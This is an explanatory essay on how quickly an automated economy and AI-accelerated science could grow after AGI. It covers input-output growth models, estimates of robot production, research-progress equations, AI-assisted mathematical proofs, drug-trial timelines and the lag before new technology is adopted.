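The Japanese company FANUC has run a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001 where robots assemble other FANUC robots around the clock, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). But people elsewhere still mine the ore, make the steel and put up the buildings. An industrial explosion would require machines to do all of that as well.

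### The Von Neumann growth rate

The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it. The data for it come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was right to within a couple of percentage points.

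Imagine an economy with two industries and no workers. One makes materials and the other makes machines, which both industries need. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| For every $1 of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials it uses up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines it must own | $2.00 | $1.00 |

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year, which takes $40 of materials. The materials industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to make $50 to have $40 left over. The machine and materials industries each own $100 of machines, or $200 in total. Over the year $20 of these wear out, so the $100 of new machines replaces them and adds $80. The stock of machines grows by 40% a year, which is this economy's Von Neumann growth rate.

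The same economy would grow more slowly with a different mix of industries. If it makes $100 of materials and $50 of machines a year, and $25 of its $250 of machines wear out each year, then after replacing those it adds only $25 of machines, or 10%. More than half of the materials pile up unused. The economy has to enlarge its machine industry before it can grow at 40%.

With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

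x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of each industry, A the goods each one uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each one must own. The Perron–Frobenius theorem for matrices without negative entries implies that exactly one mix of industries can grow in step at the highest possible rate, g. Growth compounds continuously, so output doubles every 0.69/g years, or every 1.7 years if g is 0.4 a year.

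### From one year to two

Binder applied this method to the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using 2017 tables for 398 industries and official figures on the equipment each industry owns. Binder assumes that machines do all the work and that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods. The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds the costs of growth one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in each new row.

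| Cost added | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Dearer minerals and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could do maintenance faster than human crews but machines would still need to cool.

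Replacing workers costs little in this calculation. A $30,000 robot working nearly all the time does work that would cost about $260,000 a year if people did it at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, where one server can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers, assuming a mid-range estimate of the brain's computing power. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time for plants running day and night rises from 11 months to 18.

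Faster growth forces miners to use poorer deposits. Binder allows for this by doubling the equipment needed for mining and drilling. Copper supply is one of the tighter constraints. Miners worked ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and work ore with about 0.5% today, and an economy ten times as large would push them towards 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock crystals, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times more energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, with somewhat thicker cables. Iron and aluminium ores are abundant enough not to limit growth.

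**Delays.** A half-built factory produces nothing. This matters little when an economy grows by 2% a year, but if output doubles every ten months, materials that sit in a building site for two years could have more than quadrupled. Binder assumes delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Six months corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders add materials gradually, so each item waits about half the building time on average. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

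The last row accounts for consumption, using a standard economic model of how much people save. With the settings used, people reinvest a little over half of their output. This roughly doubles the doubling time, a larger increase than any other factor causes.

The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for other rich countries and found doubling times from 1.0 years for France to 1.8 for Germany, compared with 1.3 for the United States using the same tables. Binder left out Britain and Ireland because their data were unreliable, and found no reliable figures for China.

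### Why the first doubling is slow

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. The United States, like the toy economy with too many materials, makes too few machines. Machinery is about 1% of its output today and would be about 17% in that mix. Construction would rise from about 5% to 20%, and primary metals from under 1% to nearly 7%.

Binder modelled the transition with 71 groups of industries, keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because so little of either exists now. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is less room to redirect other resources into it, and power stations need a lot of equipment for each unit of output. Electricity output doubles in about four years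 and again in another two. Binder uses it as the best single measure of the size of the economy because everything else needs energy.

If people reinvest half of output and construction takes six months on average, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. If they reinvest only 30% and construction takes a year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. Reinvesting more than about 70% makes almost no difference, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

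Even a small group of investors could start the process. If they put 13% of the country's output each year into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes, the robot economy would match the existing one in about five years. If they put in only 0.1% a year, it would take about twelve. The much smaller investment adds only about seven years because most of the robot economy's growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

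The United States owns about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals that a fast-growing robot economy wouldn't need. When Binder let the model dismantle these and reuse the parts, the first doubling came at most a few months sooner, even with unrealistically high recovery rates. People still live and work in most of the buildings, and a spare house contains little that a machine-tool factory can use.

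Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction crews. More people might even work in factories while the investment boom lasted.

The model also starts with mature robots and investors who move at once, which makes the transition look too fast. But it starts with the 2017 economy, and by the time AGI arrives, companies may already have moved a lot of resources into chips, power and robots, which would shorten the transition.

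### How many robots the world could make

Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Sales of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, are about 570,000 a year and double only every eight years.

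Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027 and demand for robots became practically unlimited. New factories take six to nine months to build in China if spending is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them.

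The scarcest parts in humanoid robots are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one at each joint. Current factories make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if none go to other uses. Making more doesn't require clean rooms, as chipmaking does. Denain and Rivière think that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need unusual luck.

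If each robot worked around the clock and replaced four people, 10 million robots a year would add the labour of 40 million people, about 1% of the world's workers. Robots would therefore remain scarce for several years after they became capable. The forecast assumes people run the scale-up and mostly leaves out robots that help to build robots. In Binder's transition model, which includes them, the number of robots in use passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run day and night.

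Prices would fall as production grew. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as happened with solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings, would bring the cost of a $100,000 robot down to about $10,000.

### How much faster it could go

The production methods of 2017 suit an economy where workers are expensive and equipment lasts for decades. Binder therefore also calculated the growth rate with methods that suit cheap robot labour, still using only technology that exists or once existed. The doubling time then falls to four to eight months if the economy reinvests everything, or about twice that if it reinvests half.

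Part of the gain comes from leaving out things that firms only need because they employ people, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this step, which on its own brings the doubling time to about nine months. A further gain comes from using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so the machine's durability would be worth very little.

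Some industries could also grow faster if robots used production methods from the 1940s. Since 1947, American industry has progressed mostly by replacing workers with machinery, so making a ton of steel now requires more equipment. Over that time, the US economy's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest it could grow by reinvesting all its output, has fallen by more than half. This part of the estimate is less certain, because an old input-output table may describe a different product under the same name, and nobody has tried to run a modern economy with such old methods.

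Binder has calculated a limit on how fast the energy supply alone could double with more advanced technology. A solar panel adds no net energy until it has produced as much as it took to make, which takes about a year for today's large solar farms. Binder designed a system of thin plastic panels that last a year, with iron-based batteries and power lines to carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres. It would produce as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. Counting the factories that make it and the time they take to build, the system could double in about 16 days.

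This is an upper limit on growth, not a forecast. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder thinks they could slow growth more. The design also relies on panels that nobody makes at scale and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours.

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describe growth in three stages.

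In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Sensors and phone cameras would let it watch each job, give advice in real time and coordinate whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. This stage needs no new robots, so it could start soonest, but the tenfold figure looks too high. In Binder's data, a factory better than 90% of its industry gets about 50% more output than the average from the same inputs, and better management, research, computing and worker education explain only about a third of such gaps. Bringing every factory up to that standard in these areas would then add less than 20%. Davidson and Hadshar's figure for firms may count output per worker, which varies more because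 some firms own more machines. But more workers can't produce ten times as much with the same machines.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a first doubling time of about a year in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which adds about half the value of its equipment each year. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management and night shifts could halve. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. That estimate has to rise to include building the robot factories, then fall because AI does the design work. The first method closely resembles Binder's, so the agreement between his estimate and theirs is weaker support than it looks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that robots could multiply faster than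 they pay for themselves, because such high returns would attract outside money.

Growth would then accelerate as production experience made robots cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. The number of robots would grow about 500-fold in a little over five years.

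The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms. The evidence here is mostly biological. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the limit on doubling time. But fruit flies eat fruit that already exists, whereas an industrial economy has to double its mines and power supply too. A reader of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* also objected that factories running on solar panels couldn't double that quickly, and Binder later calculated that limit. Davidson and Hadshar call their analysis a rough research note, and the third stage is its most speculative part.

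### What could hold it back

A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The likelihood depends on several things that input-output tables leave out.

Binder's figures require robots that can do any manual job in the supply chain, which don't exist yet. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that even the most successful companies had deployed only a handful of humanoids, in carefully controlled pilots. According to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, most run for only two to four hours on a charge. Battery life alone wouldn't change Binder's results much, because if robots spent half their time charging, industry would need twice as many, which is far less than the tenfold cost increase Binder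 tested.

Getting robots to do the work at all is a bigger problem. Binder argues that this is mainly a control problem, which AGI would solve. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. These examples are good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work, but weaker evidence that robots would match workers' speed and reliability across thousands of different jobs.

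People could cover some of the gaps by moving to tasks robots couldn't do. By Erdil and Besiroglu's reasoning, production could still grow 20-fold if one task in 20 needed people. But the shortage of workers would be worst at the start, when companies needed electricians and toolmakers to build the first robot factories.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* questioned whether chip production could double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, though he or she conceded that the tables might hide a chip shortage because they group chips with a larger industry. A later version of the calculation includes separate delays for chip factories and still finds a doubling time of about a year, but it assumes that AGI removes all regulatory delay and builds as fast as anyone ever has. Chips would probably still be scarce for the first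 few years after AGI, until new factories opened.

Today's economies reinvest too little to grow at these rates, but people would have a much stronger reason to save if investments doubled within a year or two. Rivalry between countries would add to the pressure to reinvest. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would be producing more than twice as much as the second after two years. Low saving would slow growth but not prevent it. Even if people consumed 80% of output, electricity would double in under six years in Binder's model, ignoring construction delays.

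Consumer demand could support growth for years. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is a little over three doublings, or about eight years on Binder's timetable. But many people would need income other than wages to buy those goods, because robots would have taken their jobs. Once everyone had reached that living standard, growth would depend on whether governments and owners wanted things with no natural limit, such as weapons or projects in space.

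**Land and permits.** Binder's solar design produces about 40 watts per square metre on average, so supplying all the energy the world now uses would take about 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden. Ten times as much energy would take nearly half the area of the United States. There is enough land for several doublings, but much of it has owners and neighbours who could object. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not stop it, because a state or country that refused the robots would lose the investment to one that accepted them. This argument is stronger for robot factories than for mines and power lines, which have to go where the ore and customers are.

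If electricity generation quadrupled in six years with the same mix of fuels, its carbon emissions would quadruple too. Oil would run short by the time the economy was about four times as large, but coal would not, and Binder says that burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. A fully electric economy would take 18 months to double with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or 17 months with nuclear power, compared with 11 months for an economy running on fossil fuels. These doubling times assume that plants run day and night and that costs are those expected for 2030.

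The summary table accounts only for a doubling of mining and drilling costs, which slows growth much less than a switch to solar would. A solar-powered economy that reinvested half its output would take about three years to double, even without construction delays. Binder also agreed with a reader that four hours of storage isn't enough. Unless clean power gets cheaper or countries accept much more warming, about three years is a better estimate of the doubling time than two for an economy that otherwise keeps its 2017 methods.

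### The fastest precedents

Whole industries have doubled within months in wartime. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which demand for a complex product jumped. The table converts their yearly growth figures into doubling times.

| Product | Doubling time before | Doubling time after demand jumped |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 9 months | 6 months |
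| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | Almost no growth | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | Almost no growth | 16 months |

Governments achieved the wartime rates by taking workers, steel and factories away from other uses. Car plants, for example, switched to military vehicles. This resembles the start of Binder's transition, when machinery and metals grow quickly at the expense of everything else, so it doesn't show that everything can grow quickly at once. Even with huge government spending, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

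Whole economies have grown more slowly. American output grew by 17–19% a year between 1941 and 1943, fast enough to double in about four years. China's industrial output grew by roughly 15% a year at its fastest, which doubles it in five. Both countries could draw on large numbers of people who were unemployed or working on farms, a supply that eventually runs out. Robots would remove that limit, which is the main reason to think an automated economy could grow faster.

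Binder's first doubling, at four to five years, is therefore about as fast as the best national precedents, which people achieved without AGI. The later doublings, at one to three years, would be faster than any large economy has managed, so the case for them rests on the input-output calculation and on robots that don't exist yet. Technology would also probably keep improving during that time. Binder expects AI minds to far outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and any better machines the AIs invented would change the growth rate again.

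## Scientific research and new technology

How far machines improve depends on research, and most fields of research need physical experiments as well as thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Progress over the last century included penicillin, nuclear weapons, digital computers and genetic engineering.

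### A century in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that AI's capacity for research was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run AI was growing 2.5-fold and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling tenfold. Once AI did as much research as people do, total research effort would grow hundreds of times faster than it does now.

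Progress wouldn't rise in proportion to effort. They use a version of the equation that economists apply to software research:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is total research effort and α is a constant. As in software, λ reflects duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes", and β reflects ideas getting harder to find, which they call "fishing out". MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, based on estimates for the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The returns to research effort (λ/β) are then about 0.31, far below estimates of around 1 for AI software. Doubling all the research ever done would raise the level of technology by only about a quarter.

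With effort growing by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century. Fitting that into a decade takes two increases in effort:

1. To start at ten times the usual pace, effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow ten times as fast as it does now. That is 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade.

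Together these amount to a roughly 600-fold increase in effort. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double about every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers.

| Growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Software efficiency | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
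| Computing power for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, AI matches human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and there is no software feedback loop. Even so, the equation gives more than 300 years of progress in ten. (A later passage in the paper puts the conservative rise at ten billion-fold, but the growth rates in the scenario multiply to ten million.)

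MacAskill and Moorhouse present the scenarios as imagined cases and describe their similar projections for the coming decade as guesses. λ is also uncertain, because overcrowding is hard to distinguish from ideas getting harder to find. There is better evidence for the second effect. The world's effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at about the same rate.

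The estimate depends heavily on how well millions of AI researchers could work in parallel. The economist Philip Trammell suggested a version in which each tenfold rise in research effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. A ten-million-fold rise then makes progress only 13 times faster, compared with about 180,000 times in the original equation, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear in that version.

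### Where intelligence runs into limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) how much being smarter helps with a task when intelligence is already plentiful. Amodei imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and lists five things that would still hold them back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cell cultures take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones finish.
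- Useful data may not exist. Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that isolate one effect from thousands of others.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately keeps the forecast useful for only ten more days.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
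- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of the limits on scientific research over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. The speed of research then depends on how quickly AI finds these workarounds.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical limits by giving thinking a weight of 0.7 in research and everything else, such as equipment, a weight of 0.3. These weights roughly match the split of research spending between staff and other costs. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade would need about a 10,000-fold rise in thinking, still far less than the rise in their conservative scenario. But their formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. The table shows how much this assumption matters, with λ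 and β held constant.

| Assumption | Progress in ten years |
|---|---|
| Research needs only thinking, which grows 10 million-fold | Over 300 years |
| Elasticity of 1, equipment fixed, thinking grows 10 million-fold | About 170 years |
| Elasticity of 0.5, equipment fixed, unlimited thinking | About 18 years |
| Elasticity of 0.5, ten times the equipment, unlimited thinking | About 55 years |

An elasticity of 0.5 is within the range that economists estimate for capital and labour in the whole economy, though it may not hold for science. A tenfold increase in equipment looks affordable. Research and development takes 2–3% of world output, and less than a third of that pays for anything other than staff, so the increase would cost less than a tenth of world output. However, the table leaves out the time needed to build the laboratories.

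MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so fast fields could make up for slow ones. They think a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even without any progress in medicine. The arithmetic is right, but Baumol's cost disease could reduce the weight of the fastest fields in that average. A century of progress that came mostly from mathematics would also count for much less on Cotra's measure, which includes only physical technology. The effect on daily life therefore depends on which fields speed up.

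| Field | How researchers test an idea | Typical time for one test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer checks the proof | Hours to days |
| Software | They run the program | Minutes to weeks |
| Protein design | They make the protein and measure it | Weeks |
| Drugs | They treat patients | Months to years |
| Particle physics | They build a larger accelerator | A decade or more |

### Mathematics and software

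Mathematics has already sped up greatly. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He and Claude found it in about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose some of the directions, and Claude did more and more of the work towards the end.

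Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof of the hypothesis one day after its release. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could have read it in a day, or probably in a lifetime. Dozens of people ran the code, and several independent programs checked the result. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, computer checking is trustworthy because the part of Lean that checks proofs is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

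AI can also check old mathematics quickly. About 100 mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days, which required resolving 34 significant problems in the published record. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians already had a proof in both cases, so these projects are evidence about the speed of checking and repair, while the Riemann proof is better evidence about discovery.

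Mathematics suits AI because agents can try many approaches in parallel without waiting for a laboratory. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents settled another of the field's most famous problems in September 2026 by finding that the equations of fluid flow can break down.

Some mathematical problems had remained open mainly because too few people worked on them. In October, an OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof built on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished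 the proof by the 1990s.

Witten also thinks the proof is unlikely to change how physicists work, because experiments had already confirmed the theory's predictions very precisely. The other half of the problem, which could help explain why quarks bind together, has no earlier work like Balaban's to build on, and Witten guesses that a solution is far off. Proving the Riemann hypothesis may have a similarly small effect on technology at first, since mathematicians had long worked out what would follow if it were true. By contrast, a faster program is useful as soon as it passes its tests.

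### Protein design

Biologists used to work out the shape of a protein by experiment, often over months or years. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted more than 200 million protein shapes. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. But a predicted shape doesn't show everything a protein does in a cell, so laboratories still have to run experiments.

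AI can also design new proteins. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its AlphaProteo system had designed proteins that attach to seven of eight chosen targets. For those seven, 9% to 88% of the designs worked, depending on the target. Older methods often required thousands of attempts to get a few successes.

Better designs save time mainly by reducing the number of rounds of testing. Suppose each round takes one week of design and three weeks in the laboratory, and a team needs five rounds, or 20 weeks. Instant design would only cut this to 15 weeks. If the designs were also good enough to succeed in the first round, the project would take three weeks.

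Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes, which suggests that a shortage of ideas caused some of the delay. However, a list of successful tools leaves out equally promising ideas that failed in the laboratory, so it probably exaggerates the gain from better ideas.

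### How much faster drugs could arrive

After discovery, a new drug goes through animal tests, three phases of human trials and a regulator's review. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives typical durations from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 tests safety in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works and takes up to two years. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years.

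A hypothetical drug needs three years of discovery, one year of animal tests, half a year of Phase 1, a year and a half of Phase 2, three years of Phase 3 and one year of review. The trial lengths are within the FDA's ranges, and the other figures are round numbers. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Time to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | None |
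| Discovery takes no time | 7 years | 1.4 times |
| Each trial phase starts halfway through the one before | 6 years | 1.7 times |
| Regulators decide on Phase 2 results | 3.75 years | 2.7 times |
| Regulators review results as they arrive and finish within a month | 2.8 years | 3.5 times |

The most advanced real example is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. *AI is finding drugs faster* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate. Insilico says traditional methods take 2.5 to 4 years, so AI may have saved 1 to 2.5 years.

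The Phase 3 trial began in September 2026, and the main results are due around the end of October 2029. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start if all goes well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Each patient takes the drug for 52 weeks, so recruiting the 320 patients and other work take up about two of the trial's three years. Adding hospitals could shorten that part. If every patient started in the first month, the results could arrive in a little over a year, but greater intelligence would not shorten the 52 weeks without a different way to measure success.

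Once discovery takes no time, letting regulators decide from Phase 2 results saves more time than any other change in the table, but they would approve many drugs that Phase 3 would have rejected. By the FDA's figures, only 25–30% of drugs in Phase 3 move on. Industry data suggest a better rate. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that regulators approve about 12% of all drug candidates, which would require about half of drugs in Phase 3 to succeed.

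Earlier approval makes more sense when a drug's effect is large and easy to see. In September 2026 the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a cancer drug, after tumours responded in 46% of patients in a 116-person trial with no comparison group. Whether it counts as AI-discovered depends partly on the definition, because the company that discovered it combines computation with laboratory work. AIAIAI.FYI counts no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval as of October 2026. An FDA decision on zasocitinib, the closest candidate by its count, is due in early 2027, though people also dispute how much AI contributed to it.

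### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best precedent for moving a medicine quickly from design to use. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, Phase 3 began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised emergency use on 18 December. This took about 11 months, while the previous record, for the mumps vaccine, was about four years. Full approval followed in January 2022.

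An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two of those 342 days. The programme was fast because companies started each trial phase before the previous one had finished, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Researchers had also spent years studying related coronaviruses, so they already knew which part of the virus to target.

Moderna enrolled 30,000 volunteers in the Phase 3 trial of its Covid-19 vaccine and needed enough of them to fall ill to compare the vaccine with a placebo. The virus was spreading fast, and more volunteers would have produced those cases sooner. But the two doses were four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least two months of safety data on half of the volunteers after their second dose. Those steps took about three of the four months between the start of Phase 3 and Moderna's application for authorisation.

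Human planners achieved all this, so much of the delay in ordinary drug development must come from money, caution and organisation. AI could help with the organisation, and a richer economy could afford to build more factories for drugs that might fail. The precedent applies less well to slow diseases. A drug meant to prevent heart attacks over ten years needs either a very long trial or an early sign, such as a blood test result, that reliably predicts them.

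### Large physics experiments

Particle physics is even slower because testing a theory sometimes requires a new machine. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, started it in 2008 and announced the particle's discovery in 2012, after about two years of high-energy collisions.

Amodei points out that physicists already have many theories but too little data to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by speeding up construction of a bigger accelerator. CERN's proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider needs a tunnel about 91 kilometres long and would start operating in the 2040s. Robots could dig and build faster, so progress in particle physics might depend more on industry than on theorists.

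### Simulation and better-chosen experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect plentiful AI labour to loosen many of these limits. AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into planning the remaining experiments. Laboratories could run more experiments in parallel, with people doing the physical work at first and robots doing it later.

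Drug trials provide some evidence that AI helps researchers choose better candidates. Heffernan cites an analysis of 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials by March 2026, which found that 77.8% succeeded in Phase 1, compared with the FDA's general figure of about 70%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (2026) reports that 45% of Phase 2 drugs from AI-focused companies advance to Phase 3, compared with 29% across the industry. If both gaps are real, about 35% of AI candidates reach Phase 3 instead of 20%. Early trials would then yield about 1.7 times as many Phase 3 candidates per pound spent, though no individual drug would arrive sooner.

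The evidence for the Phase 2 gain is mixed. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites an earlier analysis, from 2024, that put the Phase 2 success rate for AI-developed drugs at 40%, no better than usual. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, says that too few of them have finished late-stage trials to show a higher clinical success rate.

Simulated trials have less evidence behind them. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, gave the news agency Reuters its predictions for several major drug trials before the results came out, and KSL reports that five of the first six were right. One correctly predicted the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that its maker, Novartis, had expected to earn $5 billion a year. The simulation wrongly predicted that another Novartis drug would work. Coin tosses would get at least five of six right about 11%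 of the time, so the record is promising but far too short for a regulator to rely on.

Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemistry, says that scientists have good models of atoms and proteins but "we don't have good computer models for patients". AI could help build them, but the models would need data from real patients and would have to be tested against real trials. The first drugs designed after AGI would therefore probably still go through human trials, and simulations could replace more of those trials only as they built up a record of accurate predictions.

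## Adoption by companies and households

An approved drug or a finished program changes little until people use it. The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and coming into wide use. Long lags are the main reason impact takeoff could be much slower than capability takeoff.

### Why working technologies spread slowly

Suppose an insurance company buys an AI that can assess a claim in a minute. Staff used to spend two hours on each assessment, but customers waited 20 days for their money because each claim also had to wait for photographs, a repair estimate, a manager's approval and the weekly payment run. The AI saves some wages, but customers still wait almost 20 days. To pay them sooner, the company has to reorganise the other steps, which belong to different departments.

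An insurer that adopts AI to handle claims has to clean up its old records, write new procedures and retrain staff. Economists call this spending complementary investment, and it is often larger than the spending on the technology itself. The insurer's claims database may be decades old and accept entries only through a screen designed for clerks. The insurer is liable if the AI wrongly refuses a claim, so its lawyers may want an employee to sign every decision. Managers may want to see a good track record before they trust the AI, but it can't build one until somebody uses it.

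*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, describes a well-known example of slow adoption. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't reach half until about 1920.

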